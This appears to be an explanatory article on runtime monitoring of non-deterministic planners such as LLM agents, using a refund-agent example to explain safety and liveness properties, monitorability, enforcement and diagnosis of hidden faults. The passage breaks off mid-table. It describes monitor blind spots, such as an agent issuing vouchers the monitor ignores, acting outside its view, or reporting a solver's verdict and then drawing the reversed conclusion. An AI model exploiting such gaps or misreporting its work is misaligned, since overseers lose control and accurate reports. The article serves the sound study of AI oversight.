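# Whether a deterministic monitor can reliably detect when a non-deterministic planner has gone wrong

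## The monitor, the planner and what counts as going wrong

A runtime monitor is a program that watches another program as it runs and gives a verdict on its behaviour. Engineers put monitors around components that they cannot fully check in advance, such as flight-guidance software, driving systems and, more recently, agents built on large language models. Here, the watched component is a planner, which chooses the actions. Nobody can usefully read its inner workings, and its choices can differ from one run to the next. The monitor is a separate, much simpler program, and it is deterministic. How reliably it can detect that the planner has gone wrong depends a good deal on what people mean by "wrong" and how much of that they wrote down beforehand.

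As the planner acts, software around it records events, and the finite record that reaches the monitor is called the trace. For a language-model agent, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) defines the trace as a sequence of tool calls followed by a final text response. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as a calendar or a payment system, and consists of the tool's name and its arguments. The monitor compares the trace with a behavioural specification, which is fixed before the run and states what the planner may, must and must not do, precisely enough to be checked. *Challenges in High-Assurance Runtime Verification*, a NASA paper by Goodloe, expresses this task in logical terms as deciding whether a trace τ satisfies a specification φ.

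After a bad verdict, the system can alert a human, block the proposed action, or switch to a simpler trusted component. Engineers call the switch runtime assurance when it happens before the system crosses a safety limit. An alarm that sounds after money has left an account is too late to prevent the loss, so it helps to measure detection and prevention separately. The detection rate is the share of failures on which the monitor raises an alarm, and coverage is the share that it detects and averts in time. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs (or sound moments, where a study counts those) that set off an alarm.

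The idea of monitoring a planner predates the non-deterministic planners it is now applied to. In its 1969 design, Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, carried out plans without checking whether each step had worked. According to Williams College's *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*, almost every plan of any length failed somewhere because of problems such as wheel slippage and measurement errors. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described an executor for the institute's robot that tested, before every action, the facts on which the rest of the plan depended, and then went on, repeated a step or called for a new plan. It took those facts from the planner's proof that the plan would succeed, which an opaque planner does not supply. In industrial safety, IEC (2000), a catalogue of techniques from the International Electrotechnical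 Commission, describes programs that detect anomalous data or control flow and react in a predetermined way. Engineers in that field call a separate monitor that holds a main computer to safe actions a "safety bag". Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute developed the Simplex architecture, which *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) presented as a way to change control software safely while it runs. Lui Sha's 2001 paper on Simplex, as Crenshaw (2008) summarises it, describes switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. Runtime verification, a field in which researchers generate monitors from formal specifications, got its name from a 2001 workshop.

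### Where the variation comes from

A program is deterministic if it always gives the same output for the same input and stored state. A non-deterministic planner can give different outputs for the same visible input. In language models, some of this variation is deliberate. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, computing a probability for each candidate and drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how likely the model is to pick less probable tokens, and at temperature zero it always takes the most probable one.

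Yagubyan measured how sampling affects an agent's actions. He ran six models ten times on each of 19 tasks, at temperature 1.0. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same call, so all the variation in the 1,140 traces came from the models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the order of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments 0.69. (The argument score drops to zero wherever two runs call different tools at the same step, so it partly measures tool order.) Combinations of model and task with a steady tool order were correct in 90.2% of runs, against 61.2% for the others. Variation in arguments had no detectable relation to success, but this probably doesn't carry over to an agent that pays people, because the amount of a payment is an argument. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, studied question answering by search and counted between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct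 action sequences per ten runs on identical inputs.

In practice, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, where in theory it should always give the same one. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which an open model, Qwen3-235B, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, the most common of them 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

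The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order in which a server adds numbers depends on how many requests it is processing together, which depends on how many other people are using it at that moment. The difference usually has no effect, but when two candidate tokens are nearly tied it can reverse their order, and every later token is then generated from different text. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) report one such reversal in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*. In one run "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. They ran models at temperature zero on twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For one small reasoning model in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on a mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation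 of about 9 percentage points. The variation disappeared in 32-bit format, and on a larger set of problems it was only about 1 point even in 16-bit format.

Engineers can remove this kind of variation, but doing so slows the system down. When Thinking Machines Lab substituted routines that add in the same order regardless of load, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for LMSYS's version, which also accepts a seed with each request so that even random sampling repeats exactly. Thinking Machines Lab also notes that the original server was already deterministic, given exactly the same set of requests from all its users. It looked random to each user because they couldn't see the other users' requests,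 which is why the definition above refers to *visible* input.

Fixing the random seed does not remove variation that starts outside the model. For example, a database may change between two runs, a tool may time out, or another customer may buy the last item in stock. The planner may also change, because its supplier retrains it or because it learns while in use. Traces recorded before the change are then weak evidence about the current planner. The monitor may not be notified of either kind of change.

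### Repeating exactly is not the same as being predictable

Opacity is separate from non-determinism. A route planner with public code that chooses randomly between two roads is non-deterministic but transparent. A language model with fixed arithmetic and a fixed seed is deterministic, yet nobody can predict from its billions of parameters how it will respond to a newly worded request. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found a similar problem. Most coped well with injected tool faults, but many remained sensitive to paraphrased instructions.

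The same study measures repeatability separately from quality. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, while one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it, and outcome consistency was still low across all the models.

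So making the planner repeatable would not make the monitor redundant. Testers could then run a request once and know how it would go under the same conditions, but they could never run every request that customers might send. With a non-deterministic planner, even a tested request can go differently next time. *Nondeterministic Behavior and Legibility in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that a car may pass a pedestrian test because a random path planner happened to pick a route that missed the pedestrian, so a pass of that sort is weak evidence that the car will avoid pedestrians in future.

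### Why engineers want the monitor deterministic

Because a deterministic monitor always gives the same verdict on the same trace, each trace needs testing only once. After an accident, investigators can replay the stored record and find the event at which the alarm sounded or should have sounded. Predictability also matters to regulators. Goodloe notes that DO-178C, the guidance for certifying aviation software, has no provision for systems whose behaviour is unpredictable at certification. A monitor can provide assurance about such a system only if people have grounds to trust the monitor.

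Those grounds can include proof. Goodloe's group works with Copilot, a language for writing monitors that run in constant time and constant memory. One of its specifications is a fixed formula over the relative position and velocity of two aircraft that must stay a minimum distance apart, typically five nautical miles. An automatic prover confirmed, among other things, that the formula gives the same answer whichever aircraft does the calculation. Nobody can currently prove a comparable statement about a large language model acting as judge. Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents had kept the rules, and they list the judge's reliability among their study's limitations.

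Determinism alone guarantees little, though. A monitor that never raises an alarm is still deterministic. Determinism ensures only that identical traces get the same verdict, and two runs of the same request can produce different traces, which may correctly get different verdicts.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* shows how much a simple checker can achieve in a favourable case. In its example, a fast sorting program that nobody has managed to verify can rearrange the items on a list but cannot add, alter or delete any. When it finishes, the checker makes a single pass through the list to confirm that the items are in order. If the check fails, or the program overruns its time limit, a slow but verified sorting program does the job instead. The system as a whole then sorts correctly whatever the fast component is, which could be a human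 being, as Sha observes, or equally a planner that behaves differently every time.

This example favours the monitor, however, because a correct answer is completely defined, the monitor sees the whole answer, and nothing irrevocable happens before the check. Sha says that control systems often lack such a definition, because no one can determine whether a given steering command is the correct one. The Simplex monitor therefore checks only whether the command would leave the system in a state that remains stable. If it might not, the monitor rejects the command; otherwise it accepts the command, which may still be a poor one. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller should stay within the range that a simpler controller, based on the 747's, can handle.

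### A refund agent and its five rules

Suppose that an online shop gives a language-model agent the job of handling refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up orders, checks identities and issues payments through tool calls, and a monitor receives a record of the calls and replies. The shop has adopted five rules:

1. The agent pays no refund before an identity check.
2. Every request eventually gets a reply.
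3. The refund equals the amount truly owed.
4. Fewer than 1 refund in 1,000 is wrong.
5. Identical requests get the same decision.

The case resembles existing tests. One of the two benchmarks Rabanser and colleagues used simulates customer service, with agents that issue refunds and change bookings. The constraints they checked there included identity verification and correct transaction amounts. Wrong charges or refunds were the most frequent breach across all the models.

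### Failure and violation

A violation is a breach of the specification. A failure is behaviour that the people responsible would reject, whether or not the specification forbids it. The refund agent can produce either one without the other, both together, or neither.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule |
|---|---|---|
| **The shop would reject it** | The agent pays a stranger without an identity check. | The agent checks the identity, pays the right sum, and pastes another customer's home address into its reply. |
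| **The shop would accept it** | The agent skips the check for a customer whom an employee has just identified by telephone. | The agent handles an ordinary refund properly. |

The case of the customer identified by telephone is less serious. The monitor follows the shop's rules correctly, and the shop counts the result as a false alarm. The leaked address is much worse, because a monitor that applies the five rules without error will raise no alarm. Better programming of the monitor cannot fix this, because the defect is in the rules the shop wrote.

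The gap between failures and rule violations limits how many failures a monitor can detect. A monitor that raises an alarm on every violation and on nothing else detects only the failures that are also violations, so if 60 of 100 failures break a rule, its detection rate is 60%. Real monitors may do worse, because some failures leave no evidence in the trace and some rules are not monitorable, meaning that after some traces no continuation could settle whether the rule holds.

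Adding rules lets the monitor catch more failures, but only those that somebody foresaw and could express. Goodloe gives the example of a self-driving car that must not hit pedestrians. The rule "Maintain five meters distance from any object in the vehicle path" is precise enough to check, but he asks whether it is what the expert wanted. Careful drivers routinely break it on narrow streets. "Do not behave erratically" is closer to what the expert meant, but formalising it can be an open-ended problem.

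An anomaly detector doesn't need written rules. It flags departures from the behaviour seen in past healthy runs, so it may catch a failure that no rule covers. Yagubyan proposes a simple version that compares an agent's first two tool calls with a reference trace; in his data, 60% of the first divergences between runs fell within those two steps. But many of the divergences he recorded were harmless. An anomaly detector can also miss a failure that was already present in the runs used as its reference. If an agent has always pasted strangers' addresses into its replies and nobody has noticed, the record of healthy runs will include that leak, and the detector won't flag it when it happens again.

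## Theory: what one finite run can prove

A monitor checks the planner while it is still running, so it can use only the events so far. A few events can be enough to settle whether a run satisfies some rules, but no finite number can settle it for others. Computer scientists worked out how to distinguish these two kinds of rule in the 1980s. They were studying concurrent programs, but their proofs apply equally to a language-model agent.

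### Properties and verdicts

Let Σ be the set of events that a trace can contain. Theorists treat a complete run as an infinite sequence of these events, and a property as the set of infinite sequences that obey a rule. Real runs usually end, so *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes a finished run infinite by repeating its final state forever. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) argues for keeping infinite runs even in monitoring, because a monitor's finite trace is only the beginning, or prefix, of a run that is still going.

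For a property P and a finite trace u, the monitor's verdict V(u) is

- "violated" if uw ∉ P for every infinite continuation w,
- "satisfied" if uw ∈ P for every infinite continuation w,
- "not yet known" otherwise.

The monitor reports a violation when every possible continuation of the finite trace u violates the property P, and satisfaction when every possible continuation satisfies P. Theorists call u a bad prefix of P in the first case and a good prefix in the second. Neither verdict can change later, because extending the trace only narrows the set of possible continuations.

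Here w ranges over every possible continuation, including those this planner would never produce. The monitor therefore needs no knowledge of the planner, but its verdict may stay at "not yet known" when a person who understood the planner could already tell that the run was bound to fail.

### Rule 1 as a small automaton

The refund agent's Rule 1 forbids a payment before an identity check. Suppose each run serves one customer, and the monitor distinguishes successful identity checks, payments, and all other events. The monitor can then be an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed list of states and moves between them as events arrive.

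| State and verdict | On an identity check | On a payment | On any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked: "not yet known" | Move to Checked | Move to Broken | Stay |
| Checked: "satisfied" | Stay | Stay | Stay |
| Broken: "violated" | Stay | Stay | Stay |

The automaton starts in Unchecked. In a sound run, the agent looks up the order, checks the customer's identity, pays and replies. The verdict is "not yet known" after the lookup and "satisfied" from the check onwards, because any later payment must come after the check. In a violating run, the agent looks up the order, pays, and then checks the identity. The verdict becomes "violated" at the payment and stays "violated" after the check.

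A run also keeps rule 1 if the agent explains that no refund is due and never checks or pays. The monitor's verdict on such a run stays at "not yet known" to the end, because a payment could always come next. So the monitor catches every violation of this rule but cannot confirm every run that keeps it. If it raises no alarm, the shop knows only that no violation has happened so far.

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider draws a similar automaton for the rule that a program must not send a message after reading a file. He warns that the automaton captures this rule only if its "send" event covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones. The refund monitor likewise depends on what the shop counts as a payment. If the agent can also issue vouchers, and the monitor treats them as "any other event", the agent can give a voucher to a stranger without changing the monitor's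 verdict.

### Safety, liveness and the rule with no deadline

P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite prefix u such that uw ∉ P for every continuation w. This means that every violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing afterwards can repair it. Rule 1 is a safety property, and so is Alpern and Schneider's example of first-come-first-served, which is violated when a request is served while an earlier one is still waiting.

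P is a liveness property if every finite trace u has some continuation w such that uw ∈ P, so no partial run rules out satisfying P. Alpern and Schneider define liveness this way because a partial run that could not be extended to satisfy P would itself be a bad thing, and forbidding bad things is what safety properties do.

They also prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let S be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain all runs except those that are in S but not in P. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P. L is a liveness property because otherwise some finite trace would have no continuation in L, so all its continuations would be in S but not in P. Removing them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which contradicts the choice of S. Amjad and colleagues re-proved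 the theorem in a different way and checked their proof by machine.

Only S matters for monitoring, because an alarm can only show that a run has left S. For example, a rule might require that the agent eventually pays, and never before an identity check. Its safety part is rule 1, which the automaton above can watch, and the other part requires only that the agent eventually pays.

Rule 2, that every request eventually gets a reply, has no such useful part. After any finite trace, the agent could answer every waiting and future request, which would keep the rule, or customers could keep writing and never get another reply, which would break it. No finite trace is therefore a good prefix or a bad one. Amjad and colleagues use the same request-and-acknowledgement rule as their example of a property for which no monitor will ever be useful. A monitor can't settle the rule because it combines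 "every request" with "eventually". "The agent replies at least once" is also a liveness property, but a monitor can confirm it at the first reply.

The shop can repair rule 2 with a deadline, such as requiring a reply within 20 events of each request. A request followed by 20 events without a reply is then a bad prefix, so the new rule is a safety property. If one reply answers everything outstanding, the monitor needs only 22 states: one for nothing outstanding, 20 for the number of events since the oldest unanswered request (0 to 19), and one for a violation. The new rule is stricter than the old one, since a reply that first comes on the 21st event breaks it. It also counts events rather than minutes, so if the agent hangs and produces no events, the count stops and the monitor raises no alarm, however long the customer waits. To catch that, the shop needs a clock that adds its own events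 to the trace.

The shop can also check for replies when each case closes. If "case closed" is always the last event of a run, then "no case closes with a request unanswered" is a safety property, although an agent can satisfy it by never closing the case.

### Degrees of monitorability

Formally, a property is monitorable if every finite trace u has a finite continuation v such that the verdict V(uv) is "violated" or "satisfied". This definition goes back to Pnueli and Zaks. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) distinguishes this strict reading from a looser one, which requires such a continuation only for some u. Under the looser reading, a property can be monitorable even if there are runs on which the monitor can never reach either verdict.

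Theorists disagree about which reading to adopt. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) reports that there is no generally accepted notion of monitorability and that frequently cited definitions contain serious errors. It proposes sorting properties by what a monitor can guarantee for them. The table applies that idea to the refund agent, with the strongest guarantee at the top.

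| Guarantee | Example |
|---|---|
| Every run gets a verdict | The first event is an order lookup. |
| Every violation gets an alarm | Rule 1. |
| Every run that keeps the rule gets the verdict "satisfied" | The agent replies at least once. |
| A verdict always remains possible | The agent never pays twice, and it eventually closes the case. |
| A verdict is possible on some runs only | A telephone case eventually closes; in a chat case, every request eventually gets a reply. |
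| No run ever gets a verdict | Rule 2. |

(Rule 1 and "replies at least once" are on a par. A monitor can catch all the violations of one and confirm all the successes of the other.)

The rule that an agent must never pay twice and must eventually close the case is monitorable, because a second payment at any point would prove a violation. But an agent that pays once and never closes the case also breaks the rule, without ever triggering an alarm. For a monitorable property, then, a verdict is always possible, but a given violation may never produce one. Amjad and colleagues prove that all safety properties are monitorable in the strict sense, as is any combination of finitely many of them using "and", "or" and "not". But safety properties are the only ones for which every violation can be detected from a finite trace.

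The top row depends on whether runs can end. Amjad and colleagues assume that another event will always come. Aceto and colleagues allow a run to stop at any point, and then the only properties with a verdict on every run are the trivial ones that every run satisfies or every run violates.

Ferrando and Cardoso would still use a monitor for a rule like the one about telephone and chat cases. Their monitor detects when it can no longer reach a verdict, reports that it is giving up, and frees its memory. They illustrate it with a rover that inspects a nuclear facility. For the shop, "giving up" would be more informative than "not yet known", which is also the verdict on a healthy telephone case.

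### Why the planner's randomness drops out

The main positive result follows from the definitions. If P is a safety property, the trace is complete and accurate, and a program can compute whether a finite trace is a bad prefix of P, then a deterministic monitor can raise an alarm on every run that violates P and on no run that satisfies it.

The proof uses a monitor that tests after each event whether the trace so far is a bad prefix. If the run violates P, then by the definition of safety it has a bad prefix, and the monitor reaches the shortest one after finitely many events. If the run satisfies P, none of its prefixes is bad, because the run itself is a continuation that satisfies P.

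This argument does not depend on how the planner chose its events. Randomness changes how often violations occur, and so how often the alarm sounds, but it never makes a violation harder to recognise once it is in the trace. The monitor also does not need retraining when the supplier replaces the planner.

The guarantee depends on an accurate trace and enough memory, though. A monitor that misses events or receives false ones gives correct verdicts about the wrong trace. Some safety properties also need memory that grows without limit. Schneider's example is a rule that a variable must at each step equal the sum of all its earlier values, although he sees no sign that real systems' security policies need such rules. The guarantee also doesn't cover failures that break no rule.

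### Rules that compare runs

Rule 5, that identical requests get the same decision, falls outside this result because it is a hyperproperty, a requirement on a set of runs taken together. Suppose the agent approves a customer's refund request for a torn jacket in run A and refuses an identical request in run B. If rule 5 were a property, that is, a set of acceptable runs, it would have to include A, since an agent that always approves this request keeps the rule, and B, since an agent that always refuses it also keeps the rule. An agent that produces both runs would then count as keeping the rule, even though it decides identical requests differently.

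A monitor can still check some hyperproperties by storing earlier runs. *Monitoring Data Minimisation* (Pinisetty, Antignac and colleagues, 2018) studies the legal principle that a program should collect no more personal data than it needs. Its example program reads a salary and grants a benefit if the salary is below 10,000 dollars. If two different salaries give the same answer, the program is collecting more detail than it needs. The monitor stores each input with its output. It raises no alarm after (5000, yes) and (11000, no), but it does after (6500, yes). For rule 5, the shop would instead look for equal requests with different decisions.

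This works because Pinisetty and colleagues treat repeated runs as one long trace, so the second run in a conflicting pair completes a bad prefix. They point out that the monitor may never encounter such a pair, even if the program is faulty. Customers who write in their own words rarely send the same message twice, so a shop could wait a long time for two identical requests. It could instead send test requests in pairs. Pinisetty and colleagues get a definite answer for a program with finitely many inputs by trying them all, but they assume the program is deterministic, and the refund agent is not.

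Non-determinism also makes it harder to check rules about what a system is *able* to do at a given moment. *If At First You Don't Succeed* (Achilleos, Francalanza and Xuereb, 2023) considers a server that must not be able to allocate more memory at a point where it could service a query. A single run can't show a violation, because it records only one of the things the server could do next. Two runs can, if the server receives a query and services it in one, and receives a query and allocates memory in the other. But the two runs prove a violation only if receiving a query always leaves the server in the same internal state. Otherwise, the server may have been in one state when it serviced the query and in another when it allocated memory, with no fault in either. This is an exception to the principle that the planner's non-determinism doesn't matter, because the rule is about the planner's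 hidden options rather than what it did.

### Making the monitor deterministic

Monitors that engineers generate from formulas often start out non-deterministic, meaning that an event can lead to several possible next states. Such a monitor raises an alarm if any possible path reaches an alarm state. This kind of non-determinism does not involve chance, and monitors that do use randomness raise different questions.

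The powerset construction is a standard way to remove the ambiguity. Ferrando and Cardoso describe it as part of a procedure by Bauer and colleagues that begins with a rule in temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Software translates the rule into an automaton for infinite runs and works out which of its states still have an acceptable continuation. This yields a non-deterministic automaton for finite traces. The powerset construction then builds a deterministic automaton in which each state stands for the set of states the old automaton could be in after the trace so far. The software does the same for the negation of the rule and combines the two results to give the three verdicts.

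A non-deterministic automaton with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states, so the deterministic version can be exponentially larger. As an artificial example, suppose that the shop forbids a payment exactly 20 events after a fraud warning. A non-deterministic automaton needs 22 states. At any fraud warning it may start counting events, and if the 20th is a payment, the rule has been violated. A deterministic automaton cannot pick out the right warning in advance, so it must track which of the last 20 events were warnings. There are 2²⁰ possible patterns, and any two of them require different verdicts on some later payment, so it needs at least 1,048,576 states.

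In practice, a monitor doesn't have to store a million states, because 20 bits are enough to record the pattern. Schneider's automata work the same way. They may be non-deterministic, but after each event the program that runs them updates the set of states they could be in, and it rejects the run if the set is empty. This makes the verdicts deterministic, and the program does extra work at each event instead of storing an enormous table. So every finite non-deterministic monitor of this kind has a deterministic one that gives the same verdicts.

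Some tools rewrite the formula after each event, instead of using an automaton, so that it states what the rest of the run must satisfy. Amjad and colleagues prove that this gives the right verdicts, provided the tool recognises every formula that has become trivially true or false. That check can be slow, and a tool that takes shortcuts may give its verdict late. The formulas can also grow exponentially, although the tool builders they cite report that simplifying at each step keeps most practical cases manageable. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) rewrites a class of safety formulas into an equivalent normal form and proves that the monitors generated from it are deterministic.

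### Stopping the run and editing it

The shop would rather prevent a wrongful payment than detect it afterwards. If the monitor receives each tool call before it takes effect, it can stop the agent in time. Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps so far and can only halt the program. He proved that they are all safety properties. The program might stop by itself at any time, so the monitor cannot allow an unacceptable trace on the grounds that later events might make it acceptable. It must also reject a bad run after finitely many steps or not at all. Basin (2012), summarising the result, gives history-based access control as a typical example, and rule 1 is a policy of that kind.

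A monitor cannot enforce every safety property by halting the program. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can detect the breach, but time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule counts execution steps instead, halting works, because a halted program takes no more steps. This may be of little use to the shop, because a monitor that halts the agent 19 events after an unanswered request prevents a breach of the 20-step rule but leaves the customer without a reply.

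Monitors that can edit the run can enforce strictly more than safety properties, including some liveness properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker prove this in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* for monitors that can suppress the program's actions and insert their own. They require such a monitor to be sound, meaning that its output always obeys the policy, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of runs that already obey the policy. For instance, if every payment must eventually have a ledger entry, the monitor can hold each payment back until the agent makes the entry and then release both.

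Their model takes the program's sequence of attempted actions as given, but a language-model agent reads the result of each call before choosing the next. An agent whose payment is on hold may wait for a confirmation, try again or apologise to the customer. Editing also makes it easy to satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. For example, a monitor could satisfy the 20-step rule indefinitely by inserting "We have received your message" whenever the count reached 19.

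### The undecidability argument

Some people doubt on mathematical grounds that any program could reliably oversee a powerful planner. Rice's theorem (1953) says that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program's behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies similar reasoning to harm. If a checker could always tell whether a given program, on a given input, will ever harm people, we could use it to tell whether any program T finishes on any input I. We would write a new program that runs T on I and then does something harmful, and check whether the new program causes harm, which it does exactly if T finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell, for every T and I, whether T finishes.

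The argument is valid, but it concerns a different task from the monitor's. Their checker has to judge everything a program will ever do, while the monitor has to judge only whether the events so far have broken a rule. For rule 1, that means looking up one entry in a small table. Nobody can say in general whether the new program in the proof will reach its harmful step, but a monitor that receives each step before it takes effect can block the harmful one if it comes, without knowing whether T would finish. Ligatti and colleagues report a related theorem by Hamlen, Schneider and Morrisett that analysis before the run can enforce only the decidable properties of programs, while a monitor that also has access to the program's text can enforce strictly more.

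This reply assumes that the harmful step is recognisable as an event and that the monitor can block it. If either assumption fails, the monitor would have to predict harm before the act. Suppose the agent writes instructions into a file and a bank carries them out overnight, beyond the monitor's reach. The monitor must then predict from the file what will follow, and if the file contains a program, that problem is undecidable in general. The same problem arises if the monitor has to warn of a violation well in advance. Undecidability rules out only a method that works for every program, so prediction may still succeed for a particular planner. But Schneider's monitors, by definition, have too little information to predict the next step, and when the planner's choices are random, there may be no yes-or-no answer to predict.

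Engineers often get round this by checking the planner's surroundings instead. The Simplex monitor, for example, checks that a command would leave the system stable. In Schneider's terms, the monitor enforces a stronger policy that implies the one people care about. It therefore also stops some runs that would have ended well. Schneider notes that, in the extreme case, a policy can be so strong that it forbids every run.

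## Theory: failures an outside observer cannot see

The proof that a monitor can catch every violation of a safety property assumes a complete and accurate trace, but real traces are incomplete. Rule 3 of the refund agent requires the refund to equal the amount actually owed. That amount depends on what the customer sent back, which a monitor can't determine from the agent's tool calls.

### Runs that look the same from outside

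Let obs(r) be the trace the monitor receives from a run r. The monitor's verdict depends only on the trace, so if obs(r) = obs(r′), the two runs get the same verdict. If r fails and r′ does not, the monitor must either miss the failure in r or raise a false alarm on r′.

A more sophisticated monitor would have the same limit. A language model acting as judge would also have only the trace as input. A randomized monitor would raise an alarm with the same probability on both runs, so any increase in its detection rate on failures like r would increase its false alarm rate on runs like r′ by the same amount.

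The trace omits some things by design. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) models the monitoring of agents in two steps: a projection selects what a given monitor is authorised to see of each event, and an abstraction translates that into the monitor's vocabulary. Either step can drop an event, and the model leaves out the agent's internal reasoning. A shop may have good reasons to limit what a monitor sees, such as keeping customers' messages private. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats privacy and monitoring as opposite aims. Privacy engineers want a system to be opaque, so that an observer can never know that a secret event has happened, while a monitor's designers want the observer to find out.

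Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, study the same problem in teams of language-model agents. They show that a record of only which agents interacted with each other cannot determine whether the team's work was justified. Their fuller record adds each step's purpose and supporting evidence, but they can vouch for the final answer only if the checks on that evidence would detect every relevant fault.

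### Faults that show themselves later

A fault that the monitor can't see may still have visible effects later. Engineers call a fault diagnosable if an observer can always infer, within a limited number of further events, that it has happened. *Diagnosability of discrete-event systems* (Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues, 1995) is the standard reference.

To make this exact, let L be the set of finite runs that the system can produce, with hidden events included, and let f be the fault. Then f is diagnosable if, for every run s in L that ends with the first occurrence of f, there is a number n such that

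- for every continuation t of at least n events with st ∈ L,
- every run w ∈ L with obs(w) = obs(st) also contains f.

After n more events, no sound run still fits the trace. Diagnosis needs a model of the system because w ranges only over runs that this system can produce. The verdicts in the previous section, by contrast, allowed for every conceivable continuation.

Bollig illustrates the idea with four tiny systems. In each, the observer sees the symbol p at every step of a run that has no error. When an error occurs, the observer cannot see it directly.

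| What the observer sees from the error onwards | Can the observer infer the error? |
|---|---|
| p twice, then r forever | Yes, after two further steps |
| p forever | Never |
| One blank step, then p forever | Yes, at once |
| p for any finite number of steps, then r forever | Yes, but with no limit on the delay |

The system with the blank step is diagnosable only because the observer counts steps and notices the gap. Bollig also classifies the system with unlimited delay as diagnosable, but that system fails the stricter definition above because, however large n is, the observer may still be seeing only p.

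The theory covers rule violations as well as component faults. *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems* (2019) notes that engineers can describe correct behaviour with a specification instead of listing fault events, and then convert one form into the other.

### Rule 3 and the wrong order record

Suppose a customer has bought a coat for $60 and a jacket for $40 in separate orders, and returns one. The monitor receives the agent's calls and replies but not the customer's message. The identity check and the reply are the same every time, so we can leave them out and treat the system as an automaton with three paths from its starting state.

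| Path | Hidden events | Events the monitor receives |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, coat | The customer returns the coat. | Look up the coat order, pay $60, close the case. |
| Sound, jacket | The customer returns the jacket. | Look up the jacket order, pay $40, close the case. |
| Faulty | The customer returns the jacket, and the agent takes it for the coat. | Look up the coat order, pay $60, close the case. |

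A monitor built for diagnosis tracks the set of paths that fit the trace so far, much as the powerset construction does. If the agent looks up the jacket order, only the sound jacket path remains. If it looks up the coat order, two paths remain: the sound coat path and the faulty path, which leaves the customer with an extra $20. Both end with the same payment and the same closed case, so waiting can't distinguish them and the fault is not diagnosable.

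Recording more of what the agent does would not help either. The monitor could store the result of the lookup, but this would only confirm that the coat cost $60. The shop could require a reason for each payment, but an agent that had confused the two orders would write that the customer returned the coat.

The monitor needs an event that depends on the actual garment and doesn't pass through the agent. Suppose the warehouse records a scan of every parcel in the trace before the agent starts work. The sequence "Jacket received, look up the coat order" can then occur only on the faulty path, so the fault is diagnosable with n = 1 and the monitor can block the payment. Rule 3 becomes an ordinary safety property that requires the payment to equal the price of the scanned item. If the scan arrives a week after the payment, the fault is still diagnosable, but the scan improves only the detection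 rate, not coverage.

Several monitors with partial views can sometimes diagnose a fault together. *Decentralized Failure Diagnosis of Stochastic Discrete Event Systems* gives an example in which one monitor observes only events a and b, and another observes only a and c. After one sequence ending in the fault, the monitor that can't observe c has a 21% chance of being left with a trace that a fault-free run could also have produced. The other monitor has a similar problem because it can't observe b, but the pair can diagnose the fault because one observes what the other misses. The shop's problem is harder because a monitor on either log alone would have no grounds for an alarm. The warehouse log would show a jacket arriving, and the agent's log would show a correct refund for a coat, so someone has to join the two logs to detect the error.

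### A correct verdict and a reversed conclusion

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, prove exactly which comparisons a monitor has to make in a system that answers yes-or-no questions of logic. A language model translates the user's question into a formula. A solver, a conventional program, decides whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula, and supplies a certificate that a simple checker can verify. A language model then writes a report that restates the solver's verdict and draws a conclusion for the user.

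The model's report to the user can be wrong even when the solver is right. One of their examples is the formula (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y, which no values of x and y satisfy. The model may correctly report that the solver found it unsatisfiable and then tell the user it is satisfiable.

Three monitors are possible, each comparing two of three items: the solver's true verdict, the model's restatement of it, and the conclusion.

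| The model's answer | Conclusion against true verdict | Restated verdict against true verdict | Conclusion against restated verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
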